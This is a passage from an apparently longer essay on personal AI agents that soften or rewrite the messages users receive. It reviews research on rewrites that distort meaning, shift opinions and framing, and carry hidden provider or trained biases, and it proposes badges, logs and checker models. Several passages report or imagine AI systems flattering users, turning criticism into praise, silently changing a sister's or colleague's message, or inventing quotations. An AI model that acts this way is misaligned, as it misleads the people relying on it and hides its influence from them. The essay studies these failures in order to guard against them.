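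Summaries of science can also change how certain a claim sounds. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that many models stated results more broadly than the original papers did, and that asking them to be faithful made this worse. A user therefore can't fix the problem by adding "be accurate" to her agent's instructions. But Anthropic's Claude models didn't overgeneralise significantly, so the problem isn't inevitable.

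A sizeable minority of LLM summaries change the framing of the original text, meaning which aspects of a subject it emphasises and in what light. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in about 15 percent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. These models were already old in 2025. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models with human writers and found that the models' news summaries often contained more framing, especially on science and public health.

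Rewriting also shifts sentiment, in directions that are hard to predict. According to *CLEAR* (2025), models that rewrote arguments made English texts more negative and one set of German texts much more positive. Because the direction varies, users can't learn to allow for the shift.

Asking the model to make smaller edits doesn't help much either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The revisions significantly changed the meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewrites of personal stories turned "can't" into "cannot", used "I" less and described events in a more detached way. Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice reduced some of these changes, but the rewrites still cut words like "because" that showed how the writer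 connected events.

Most of these studies tested models that have since been replaced, and better models will presumably make fewer errors. For now, the safest approach is probably to rewrite as little of the text as possible and have a different model check the result against a specific checklist. If an agent replaces only an insult, for example, it can't distort the rest of the text.

### Messages with no harmless version

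Better models won't help when the purpose of a message is to hurt someone. Suppose someone writes to the woman, "Nobody likes you and you should leave the group." An agent could turn this into "Some members feel the group may not be the right fit for you," which is polite but hurts about as much. Or it could write "I'd love to talk about your role in the group," which is harmless but misrepresents the message. A faithful rewrite has to preserve the author's intent, and because this author was trying to hurt her, no version that doesn't hurt can be faithful.

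The objection is correct about this message, but it applies to fewer messages than it might seem to. The person who threatened to have the woman's van towed was hostile too, and a polite rewrite kept the threat. A useful test is whether the author would still want something if the reader weren't upset. The person who made that threat would still want the van moved, and the tenant would still want a working boiler, so an agent can pass on their demands without the abuse. If someone only wanted to wound her, there would be no demand to pass on. The person who told her to leave might really want her gone, and then the demand itself would hurt her.

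Some menacing messages don't look hostile. "I know what time you leave for work" contains no rude words, and an agent could easily make it sound like an offer of a lift. Softening a message like this is harmful because the recipient needs to know that she may be in danger, and she may need the exact wording for the police.

The agent can describe messages like these instead of rewriting them. It could hide the text and show a note in its place: "This message is a personal insult. It contains no request." With this marked removal, she learns who wrote the message and what they did without having to read the words. Knowing that someone insulted her may still upset her, but no truthful filter can prevent that. For the message about her journey to work, the agent would have to tell her that it may be a threat and offer her the original straight away.

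Interpreters have faced the same problem for much longer, and their professional codes are strict. The US federal courts forbid their contract interpreters to alter, omit or add anything, and require them to keep the speaker's level of language. The code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators applies the same rule to hedges, false starts and repetitions, because "I, I think it was red" is different testimony from "It was red." Under the standards of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, hospital interpreters should repeat everything, even if it seems rude, and reproduce the speaker's tone.

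The hospital standards require an interpreter to keep the speaker's tone while changing every word. SoftVoice wouldn't meet them, because it changes the tone even though it keeps every word. The standards are strict because the listener usually can't check the interpretation. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't know that "it hurts a bit" was originally a scream, just as a user can't recover an insult from an undisclosed rewrite.

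Still, these rules are too strict for a personal agent. An interpreter usually serves both sides of a conversation, neither of whom has asked to have the other's words softened, but a personal agent serves one user who has asked for that. If she knows that the agent softens the messages she receives, she isn't in the doctor's position, although she still depends on it to get the facts, threats and demands right.

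A court interpreter speaks as the witness, so "I saw him" means that the witness saw him. When interpreters need to say something of their own, such as that they misheard a word, they call themselves "the interpreter" so that nobody attributes the remark to the witness. This practice would work well for agents too. An agent could put only faithful rewrites under the colleague's name and put its descriptions of his insults under its own.

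## Whose preferences decide the edits

A message usually has several faithful rewrites, and somebody or something has to choose among them. Suppose the woman's only instruction is "make this less upsetting". The Mill Road post could begin "The council is closing Mill Road to cars from Monday", "The council is shutting drivers out of Mill Road from Monday" or "The council is making Mill Road car-free from Monday". Each could continue "and the people who voted for it should be ashamed". All three drop the insult and keep the news and the blame, so they all follow her instruction. But the second makes the closure sound like an injustice, and the third makes it sound like an improvement.

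An agent that can only remove posts must either show this one or hide it. It may misjudge what upsets her, but it can't slant the neighbour's sentence. An agent that rewrites posts could word the sentence in many ways, and her instruction rules out only a few of them. At least six parties can influence which of the remaining versions it chooses.

| Party | How the preference gets in | Extra room that rewriting gives it |
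|---|---|---|
| The user now | Clicks and requests made in the moment | A passing mood can change what people seem to have said, as well as which posts she sees |
| The user on reflection | Standing rules that she has thought about | She can ask for a particular tone, which a rule for hiding posts can't give her |
| The agent's provider | Hidden instructions, default settings and the choice of model | The provider's defaults settle any wording that her rules leave open |
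| The model's trained habits | Training, often without anyone intending it | Habits of style and opinion affect every sentence the model writes |
| An employer or parent | Control of the account or device | They can change what she reads without leaving a gap |
| Authors | Posts written with the agent in mind | An author's slant can reach her in wording that she takes to be the agent's |

### How trained habits tilt a rewrite

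Trained habits are the hardest of these influences to notice, because nobody has to choose them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

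The models pushed opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the argument. A reader would miss these changes because an opponent of gun control still sounds opposed, only less strongly.

A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict its edits. The correlation between the two across models and topics was only 0.41. When asked directly, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, but they tended to edit posts against it. The experiment imitated tools for writers, and eight of the nine models were open-weight, so a reader's agent built on a different model may lean differently, though it would be surprising if it had no lean at all.

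A small bias matters more when millions of agents share it. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this using a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their original view with the views they see around them. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100 and start at an average of 40. Each person gives 30 percent of the weight to her original view and 70 percent to the views she reads, and software moves each opinion she reads a tenth of the way towards 60.

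The first round of edits shifts what people read by 2 points on average. Readers then pass on their shifted views, which the software shifts again, and the average settles at about 43.8, a total shift almost twice as large as the first. If λ is the weight people give to their original view and *k* is the share of the distance that the software moves each opinion, the lasting shift is (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)*k*) times the first shift. This formula assumes that everyone gives the same weight to their original view and that influence is evenly balanced across the network. In simulations on real social networks, using leanings measured from one of Google's Gemma models, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the first. Real people don't average opinions so neatly, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

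Models also tend toward certain styles. Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions of the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. People made small changes in many different directions, while three models from different companies made larger changes, all in much the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked to correct the grammar added that the country wasn't ready until it could "truly reap their advantages".

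Rewriting can also weaken an argument by dropping its reasons. The rewritten arguments in *CLEAR* contained far fewer premises than the originals, partly because the models shortened the texts and merged sentences. To preserve an opinion, an agent must also recognise it. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewording a political statement without changing its meaning could change how a model judged its stance. The same agent might therefore make two neighbours who agree about Mill Road sound as if they disagree.

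If one agent rewrites everything a user's neighbours write, they may also start to sound alike to her. This seems hard to undo. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written text to match their own style, but the result was still closer to the model's style than to theirs.

### What providers can set

A provider can bias an agent with a single line of instructions. X's "Explain this post" button asks Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to add context to a post. This is labelling, but it is done for readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions for Grok five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, and collected 1,170 claims.

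For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and only 4 percent opposed it. The researchers then left out each of X's four guidelines in turn. The one that mattered was an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone reading the instructions might not have predicted the effect.

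Hidden instructions can also steer rewrites. In a separate test, the researchers put various ideological viewpoints before the request to improve a post. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the models' lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed.

Some changes to an agent's politics wouldn't appear in its instructions. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) altered a language model's internal workings without changing its prompt. Across 150 prompts on contested American issues, the altered model could express the same content in the vocabulary and emotional style of either party. Sometimes it reversed its position or attributed invented quotations to real politicians. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method to shift models' politics in several languages. It also found that, before any intervention, the larger models it tested leaned more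 to the libertarian left than the smaller ones. These findings aren't evidence that providers secretly give personal agents a political slant, but a user couldn't rule that out by reading her agent's instructions.

Authors also have some influence, because the text an agent reads can bias what it later tells its user. If the agent rewrites the text, the user may mistake the author's slant for a neutral summary.

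### What the user wants now and what she wants on reflection

Even if nobody else interferes, the woman may want two incompatible things. She may read every insulting comment under the Mill Road post and wish that she didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a first-order desire, such as wanting to read the next comment, from a second-order desire, a desire about what to want. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that acting on the desires we endorse on reflection is part of being authentic, and that recommender systems make this harder because they learn mainly from behaviour.

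Behaviour is a poor guide to what people endorse. Brown gives the example of someone whose feed stays on a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, think they are a waste of time, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The system records twelve seconds in every case and recommends similar videos.

People sometimes act against their own impulses if they have the means. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set hard-to-override screen-time limits on their phones. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over the twelve-week experiment.

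The philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar want agents to follow the preferences that users hold on reflection. Brown quotes their proposal for a language-model agent that acts as a "digital content sommelier or attention guardian". It would find out what kind of experience the user is looking for and bring her suitable content, so she wouldn't need to log in to social media. If she tends to click on celebrity gossip but would rather be productive and well informed, the agent would follow the second preference.

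A personal agent that learned from clicks would have the same weakness as the feed it replaced. The weakness would be worse if the agent could also rewrite posts, because it could learn which wordings keep a user reading. If the user lingered over slightly alarming versions of their neighbours' posts, the agent would produce more of them. A rewriting agent should probably follow the user's stated preferences and treat their behaviour only as a reason to ask what they want.

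### The argument from autonomy

The main argument for letting the user decide is that adults may choose how others address them. A patient can ask her doctor for the treatment plan without the survival odds, and a novelist can ask a friend to read the reviews and pass on only the useful points. They might be better off with the unedited version, but that is for them to judge. Telling an agent to soften a feed is the same kind of choice.

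This is a strong argument for following the user's instructions, but it doesn't justify everything an agent does while following them. By asking for less upsetting posts, the woman agreed to lose the word "idiots", but not to read "car-free" instead of "closed to cars". The more an edit depends on someone else's defaults, the less her consent justifies it. Three harder cases test the argument further.

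If a user tells her agent that she never wants to see criticism, respecting her autonomy seems to mean obeying her. But Brown's account of authenticity helps explain what she would lose. Brown thinks that to be authentic we must understand ourselves as well as act on our considered desires, and that we come to understand ourselves partly through other people. A mother, for example, might ask a brash son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month.

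People can also learn about themselves from their feeds, though not always accurately. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters. Brown contrasts this with an imaginary user called Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives to compensate. But she may be getting the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown proposes that recommender systems explain their choices, including what "users like you" means.

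Farah drew her own false conclusion from genuine posts, but an agent that rewrites criticism can supply the false conclusion directly. If "Your last three reports had the wrong figures" becomes "Thanks for the reports, and do keep an eye on the figures", the user will think her work is going well, perhaps until she loses her job. The agent could instead respect her wishes by holding criticism back until Friday, putting it gently, or hiding it behind a note reading "criticism of your work". She would still learn, sooner or later, that the criticism exists. If she insists on flattery anyway, the agent should first ask whether she wants it to apply to warnings about her job.

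Brown also sees a risk in giving people too much control. House would never have asked for the "sapphic" playlist that Spotify suggested to her, so a system that only followed her requests might have kept her from learning something important. Under the suggested compromise, the system would tell her what it has noticed and ask whether she wants more of it. An agent that holds back criticism could similarly tell its user, "Four people have commented on your figures this month. Would you like to see what they said?"

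In the second case, a user's past instructions no longer fit. After a miscarriage, she asked her agent to take any mention of pregnancy out of her messages. Two years later, the rule is still running, like a DIY-MOD filter without an end date. Her sister writes, "The baby's due in June! Will you be there?" The agent changes this to "Will you be around in June?", and the user replies that she'll be in Spain. Her sister is hurt, and because the reply fits both versions of the question, neither of them suspects that the agent changed it. If the agent had removed the message instead, her sister would have wondered why she didn't answer.

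This doesn't mean an agent should always obey the latest instruction. Someone who asks it in January to hide her former partner's posts may demand to see them at one in the morning in March, which is the situation she made the rule for. The popularity of the phone limits suggests that many people want some rules to hold even when their mood changes. The agent could let her change such a rule at any time but apply the change the next morning. The delay would keep her from acting on most impulses while still letting her drop a rule she no longer wants.

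In the third case, an employer sets the filter for an employee, as when a company buys SoftVoice for its call centre. Autonomy doesn't justify the employer's choice, because the employee hearing the softened voice didn't choose it. The employer has other justifications, since callers are addressing the company rather than the employee, and the company has a responsibility to protect its staff from abuse.

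Those justifications don't cover messages meant for the employee herself. Suppose a colleague emails, "They're cutting our sick pay. Come to the meeting on Thursday," and the company's agent turns it into "There's a meeting on Thursday about an update to benefits." If the agent had deleted the email, the colleague might have asked why she hadn't replied. Reading the rewrite, she just decides the meeting sounds dull. At a minimum, employees should be able to read such a filter's rules and open the originals.

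Parents' authority over what a child sees shrinks as the child grows up. Blocking a website for a six-year-old is ordinary parenting, but secretly rewriting what a fifteen-year-old's friends say to her interferes with her friendships, and she is unlikely to find out.

### Finding out what the user wants

The more precisely a user can state her preferences, the less other people's preferences shape the edits, but people find it difficult to be precise. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview with a language model would help. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky. A random half then answered the model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics, and qualities such as tone. The other half got written advice covering similar points and wrote a second description themselves. The system built a separate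 feed from each of a person's two descriptions, and participants rated the top 20 posts in both feeds.

Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed from the interview, 29 percent preferred their original one and 23 percent had no preference. Written advice made little difference, with 33 percent preferring the new feed and 28 percent the old one. The interview also reduced the share of disliked posts from 28 to 22 percent. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. Others found their new feed repetitive, or found that it had so many requirements that few good posts met them all.

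Participants often adopted the model's suggestions during the interview, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and Popowski and colleagues conclude that preferences partly form during the conversation. In one example, a two-sentence request for unbiased, reliable news grew into a long specification that marked posts down for excessive emojis. The user may well dislike emojis, but a model's habits can also enter the specification this way and then look like the user's instructions.

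Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people react to concrete examples. A rewriting agent could do this by showing the woman all three versions of the Mill Road post and asking which she would rather read, since she may not know that she cares about "car-free" until she sees it.

Once a system has recorded a preference, users need a way to correct it. *Pilot*, by Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), describes a tool for building Bluesky feeds. A language model can propose rules for a feed, but the user has to accept them. Users can also inspect, edit, pause or delete each rule, or return to an earlier set. A fixed procedure then ranks the posts, so the same rules and posts always give the same order. The researchers first tried a simpler version with seven people, then had ten people compare three versions with increasingly detailed controls.

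The simplest version had only buttons for seeing more or less of a kind of post, and it often inferred people's reasons incorrectly. When one participant rejected posts in a language they couldn't read, the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Nine of the ten participants trusted the most detailed version to interpret them correctly, eight trusted the simplest, and six trusted the middle one, which listed their rules but didn't show how the rules had changed the feed. With ten people, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the interviews were consistent with them. One participant said that if you don't know what a filter is doing, "you just start piling on filters".

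When users neglect their rules, stored preferences can build up until together they no longer match what the user wants, which Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt." Seven participants expected to check their rules only every week or two, and one predicted that their own quick reactions would mess up the feed in the meantime. The researchers suggest that temporary rules should expire and that the system should ask users about old ones. A yearly question about the filter might have been enough for the user whose sister is pregnant.

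Inspectable rules work less well for rewriting than for removal. In Pilot, a user can see which posts a rule has hidden. A rewriting rule such as "make this less upsetting" is easy to read, but a user can hardly tell from it how a post will be reworded. To inspect the rule properly, she needs to see some recent originals next to their rewrites.

### Whose side the agent is on

The personal agents that Yuan and colleagues propose would have to meet a stricter standard. The user could inspect which sources the agent consulted, change what it tells those sources about her, correct its judgments about whom to trust, and override or revoke its policies. The researchers suggest testing whether the result would change if the user revised a rule or the agent lost a source. This test would also suit rewrites. If changing her instructions barely alters the wording but changing the provider's alters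 it a lot, the agent is mostly serving the provider.

Yuan and colleagues warn that "a user-facing agent is not necessarily user-controlled", because a platform or model vendor may still host it, update it or influence it financially. They therefore want users to be able to take their policies to another provider, though this is mostly a proposal so far. In 200 simulated restaurant searches, they found that an agent could consult fewer sources and disclose less about the user without giving worse recommendations. They didn't test whether real users could understand or correct the agent's policies.

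People have made similar demands of web browsers, which technical standards have long called "user agents". Robin Berjon, who works on web standards, argues in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* (2021) that a browser should owe its user the kind of duties a lawyer owes a client. These include protecting the user, being discreet with her data, being honest with her, and staying loyal to her even against the interests of the browser's maker. A user who reads only her agent's rewrites depends on it much as a client depends on a lawyer.

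Loyalty would forbid a provider from adding a line that slants a user's news for the provider's own purposes. It is harder to apply to biases a model picks up in training, since a well-meaning provider can still release a model that makes every neighbour's posts sound more supportive of gun control. A loyal provider would have to test for such biases by running posts from both sides of an argument through the agent and measuring which way they shift, and then tell users the results.

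## How users lose track of changes, and what keeps them informed

In March 2018 *The New York Times* published a fact-check of President Trump's claims about trade. It quoted an earlier *Times* article as saying that America's trade deficit had narrowed dramatically during "the Time of Shedding and Cold Rocks", where the article had said "the Great Recession". An editor had been using Millennials to Snake People, a joke browser extension that swaps common phrases for ominous ones, and the quotation came from a page it had altered. Gizmodo's *New York Times Issues Correction* reported that the editor, Justin Bank, admitted the mistake on Twitter and that the error never reached the printed paper. The correction, which Language Log's *The Time of Shedding and Cold Rocks* (2018) reproduces, advised readers to disable the extension "when copying and pasting".

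A user can lose track of an edit in three ways. She may not know that her agent changed an item. She may know that it changed the item but not how. Or she may know both and forget by the time she quotes the item, replies to it or acts on it.

The *Times* error probably began when Bank forgot that the extension was on his computer. The extension left no mark on the pages it changed, and iMediaEthics' *Corrections* noted that the editors didn't notice the swap. Some users like being able to forget the extension. A reviewer on the Chrome Web Store called it "the best extension to forget about" because each new phrase then comes as a surprise.

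Once somebody suspected the extension, the original words were easy to find, because the extension uses a fixed list of substitutions that anyone can look up and reverse. A language model has no such list. The error was also easy to spot because it was absurd. A subtler change, such as "narrowed dramatically" to "narrowed", might never have been noticed.

### Whether people notice edits

People are poor at spotting altered text even when asked to look for it. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people four posts each, one in its author's own words and three refined by an AI model. Participants recognised only 43 percent of the altered posts as altered. They correctly identified 67 percent of the untouched posts, largely because they assumed a human had written anything they were unsure about.

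How far a rewrite strayed from the original's meaning didn't affect whether people detected it. When the instructions told the model to add a new idea, readers rated the posts as more trustworthy than those it had only refined. Joos and colleagues suspect that 43 percent is an upper bound, since nothing in a real feed prompts people to ask who wrote a post. But their participants were reading posts by strangers, and the woman who drives down Mill Road might well notice if her most quarrelsome neighbour suddenly became polite.

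Edited images are also hard to detect. In a test reported in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people correctly identified 56 to 64 percent of AI-edited images, depending on the editing method, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

People can look straight at an edit without recognising it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used webcams to track the eyes of 59 people as they judged whether AI had modified a series of photographs. In one photograph, the software had replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster. The size of an edit mostly determined how long people looked at it, while its plausibility determined whether they recognised it as fake. Participants looked at the altered region in about 81 percent of the edited photographs but judged only about half of them correctly. Webcam tracking is imprecise, but the difference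 between looking and recognising is large. An agent that rewrites content well will make plausible edits, like the cat, which users are less likely to recognise.

### Whether people remember

Marking a change keeps users informed only if they notice the mark and remember it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some of the AI images were captioned as AI-generated. A few minutes later, only 51.6 percent of those who had seen the captioned image said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8 percent of those who had seen it without the caption. Of those who had seen the real photograph with no credit, 47.2 percent also thought it was AI-generated.

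The experiment can't distinguish people who overlooked the caption from people who forgot it. They weren't rushing, since they spent an average of over 90 seconds on the page. One participant noticed the caption and concluded that AI had written the whole article, so a mark should also make clear which part it refers to.

Putting something into your own words makes its source harder to remember. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans and write a sentence about each one, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, participants correctly remembered where an idea had come from 92 percent of the time if they had done both steps alone, but only 38 percent of the time if the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. In the latter case, their average confidence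 was still 80 out of 100.

These people were remembering their own work, so the result applies only loosely to someone reading a filtered inbox. But the woman might read a softened message from her colleague and describe it to a friend in her own words. A week later she will probably remember what she told the friend, and she may not realize that part of it came from the agent.

A user who has seen the original may still misremember it after seeing a rewrite. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed people 24 images, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed some of them the same images again and others AI-edited versions. Those who saw the edited versions reported significantly more false memories of the originals. So if a user opens an original, the agent should probably leave it open from then on, because going back to the rewrite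 could distort her memory of the original.

### How marks wear out

The best evidence on repetition comes from security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked people to download and review three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested, some of them alarming. The 102 people in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day. At first they rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55 percent among those who always saw the same warning design and to 76 percent among those who saw a design that kept changing.

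An agent that rewrites 100 items a day would show its badge about twenty times as often. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that none of the apps did any harm, so participants may have learned it was safe to ignore the warnings. But users would learn the same about a badge, because most of the posts that carry it will be accurate.

Marks also compete for attention with everything else on the screen. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings that look similar, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, expects the same to happen to AI labels in general. Some readers may even misread a mark. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people can take a repeated disclaimer such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system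 is honest.

### Badges, highlights and the original

A badge on each altered item is the simplest remedy. It takes up almost no space and shows users that the item isn't as the author wrote it. The badge has to appear on everything the agent rewrites, because people tend to trust unmarked items more once they know some are marked.

Words seem to work better than symbols. Szczesna (2026), in *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, reports that when the European Commission tested icons for AI-generated content, an icon alone made almost no difference to how people perceived the content, but adding a specific phrase such as "voices generated by AI" did. Specific wording also makes the mark more informative, as the example of the angry colleague showed. Constantly changing the badge's design would slow habituation, but some of the designs that worked for security warnings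 jiggled or zoomed, and users wouldn't tolerate that a hundred times a day. It would be better to use a plain badge for routine edits and a visibly different one for the few that might matter.

Even a badge that the user reads may not change what she believes. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and people who knew AI had written them were persuaded just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people and an AI that told users what they wanted to hear, and found that explicit warnings made people trust the AI slightly less but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

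A reader can't correct for a change unless she knows what it was. If the agent changes "may reopen in May" to "will reopen in May", a "wording softened" badge gives her no reason to doubt the date.

Highlighting the differences addresses this directly. Kaliutau recommends keeping the original wording beside the edited sentence whenever the strength of a claim matters, so that a reviewer can quickly verify it. The drawback for a personal agent is that this shows the user the words she didn't want to read. The agent could partly solve this by highlighting the altered phrase and hiding the original wording until she taps on it. It could also show every change in full except the ones she asked for, so that she sees "may" crossed out but not "idiots". But the agent would have to know which of its changes were side effects, and if it had known that, it could have avoided them.

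Highlighting works only for light edits. If the agent rewords the entire message, all of it is highlighted, and the user learns no more than they would from a badge.

The remaining option on the item itself is to keep the original one click away. This lets the user see everything, and without it she has no way to settle a doubt. The agent has to store copies of other people's messages, including some that the senders may later delete. The main weakness is that people rarely click, as happened with the switch on Nextdoor.

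### How many errors a user would catch

Suppose an agent rewrites 100 items a day and 2 percent of the rewrites change the meaning. The 2 percent is assumed but plausible. *SlopShape* (2026) had AI models reword 1,450 blog posts with instructions to keep every claim, and a model that compared the versions judged that 98.2 percent of the rewrites did. *CHASE* (2026) audited 3,472 rewrites and found unsupported facts in 3.4 percent of them. Models did the checking in both cases and often miss changes in meaning inside a full rewrite, so the real error rates may be higher. But a post in a feed is usually shorter than a blog post and contains fewer claims to get wrong.

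The user now reads two misleading items a day. If she opens 1 percent of the originals at random, she opens one a day, with a 2 percent chance that it belongs to a misleading rewrite. Even if she recognises every error she uncovers, she will catch one only about every 50 days, and she will read 100 misleading items in that time. She also has a 36 percent chance of opening 50 originals in a row without finding an error, and she might then conclude that the agent never changes the meaning.

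Checking more originals at random doesn't help much, because she catches the same share of errors as the share of originals she opens. If she opened ten a day, she would have to read ten of the messages she wanted softened, and she would still miss nine errors out of ten.

She does much better if something directs her to the originals she should check. Suppose a second model compares every rewrite with its original, using a checklist like the one Kaliutau tested. Suppose also that it flags 80 percent of the misleading rewrites and, by mistake, 5 percent of the accurate ones. It then flags an average of 6.5 rewrites a day, of which 1.6 are misleading and 4.9 are accurate. About a quarter of the flagged rewrites are misleading, compared with one in fifty of all rewrites.

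| Originals she opens | Number a day | Misleading rewrites found |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 1 | One every 50 days |
| Every item she replies to, if she replies to five | 5 | One every 10 days |
| One of the flagged items | 1 | One every 4 days |
| All of the flagged items | 6.5 | 1.6 a day |

The 80 percent catch rate is a fairly cautious estimate, since Kaliutau's four judges caught between 76 and 100 percent of the planted changes when they had the checklist. The 5 percent false-alarm rate is closer to a guess. If the second model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the accurate rewrites, she would have to open 11.4 originals a day to find the same 1.6 errors.

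But she doesn't need to open the flagged items herself. The agent could redo each flagged rewrite, or hide the message behind a short description of what it contains. A false alarm would then use some computing time, but she wouldn't have to spend an unpleasant minute checking it. About two misleading rewrites would still get past the second model every five days, so an occasional random check is still worthwhile, ideally by a friend who doesn't mind the insults. It can reveal the kinds of error the second model misses.

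A user who opens the original of everything she replies to will find fewer errors than if she opened the flagged items, but those errors matter more. A misleading version of a stranger's opinion about the election may do no harm, but she can start a quarrel by replying to a message the agent has misrepresented.

### Restoring the original at the right moment

The *Times* advised people to disable the extension before copying, which requires them to remember that it is there. An agent could instead restore the original text automatically. When the user copies from a rewritten post, it could put the author's own words on the clipboard, and when she forwards a message, it could send the original. With this feature, the fact-check would have quoted "the Great Recession" even though the editor had forgotten about the extension.

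If a user copies half a sentence from a rewrite, the original may have no matching half-sentence, so the agent would have to copy the whole original message. She might also paste an insult into a work document without having read it. A short prompt, such as "This text is reworded. Copy the original instead?", avoids the surprise, though people who copy things all day will get used to it.

Replying needs a different approach, because the user has to know what the original said before she answers. Take the woman whose old filter turned her sister's news of a baby due in June into a question about her summer plans. When she pressed "reply", the agent could have told her that her pregnancy filter had changed the message and offered her the original. That might have hurt, but less than finding out months later why her sister had stopped calling.

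Restoration fails when the agent can't see what the user is doing. The agent can't step in when she takes a screenshot, repeats a post to someone over dinner or decides to drive down Mill Road on Monday. Decisions are the largest gap, because people make most of them away from the screen. The rewrite itself therefore has to be accurate about facts she might act on, such as dates, places and demands.

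### Logs, digests and expiry dates

A log lists every change the agent has made, with the original, the rewrite, the time and the rule behind it. Hardly anyone will read it daily. It is useful after something has gone wrong, because the user can find out in a minute whether her sister really asked about June or the agent invented the question. A friend or a second model can also audit it. But the log gathers in one place everything she asked not to see, along with a lot of other people's private correspondence, so it needs better protection than the feed.

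A periodic digest is short enough to read. Once a week, the agent could report that it reworded 700 items, removed insults from 90 of them, and flagged 45 as doubtful, with a few examples. This would remind the user that the filter exists, which is what the *Times* editor needed. It should also hold the user's attention better than a constant badge, since Vance and colleagues found that people's attention partly recovered after a day without warnings. The counts should come directly from the log, because a model summarising its own edits could introduce new errors.

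Digests come too late to prevent most mistakes. If the agent garbles the news about Mill Road on Sunday, a digest on Friday won't help users avoid the detour. Totals can also hide the only change that mattered. It would help to start the digest with a short list of doubtful edits to messages from family and colleagues.

Expiry dates deal with forgotten rules rather than forgotten edits. If a rule lapses after three months unless the user renews it, an old instruction can't go on altering her messages for years. But someone who filtered out pregnancy after a miscarriage might open her feed to an ultrasound picture because the rule had expired overnight. Asking her before it expires is kinder, though the question itself brings up the subject. And a user with twenty rules to renew will soon press "renew" without reading, just as people accept app permissions. Short expiry dates are therefore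 probably best kept for rules made on impulse.

### When the mark is what upsets her

Almost all of these remedies face the same objection, which is that marking a change reminds the user of what she asked the agent to keep out of her mind. Someone who is afraid of spiders gains little from a feed without them if thirty captions a day read "spider removed".

The objection is partly right, since visible gaps made some DIY-MOD users want to see what was behind them. But the wording of the label matters a great deal, because "spider removed" reminds a user of the spiders he fears, while "modified" reminds him that he has a filter. A little evidence also suggests that a neutral label needn't be upsetting in itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found that labelling faces as AI-generated almost immediately affected how people processed them, but found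 no effect on a brain signal associated with emotional processing. Those labels had no emotional content and concealed nothing, so the result may not apply to someone who knows that a label stands for something he fears.

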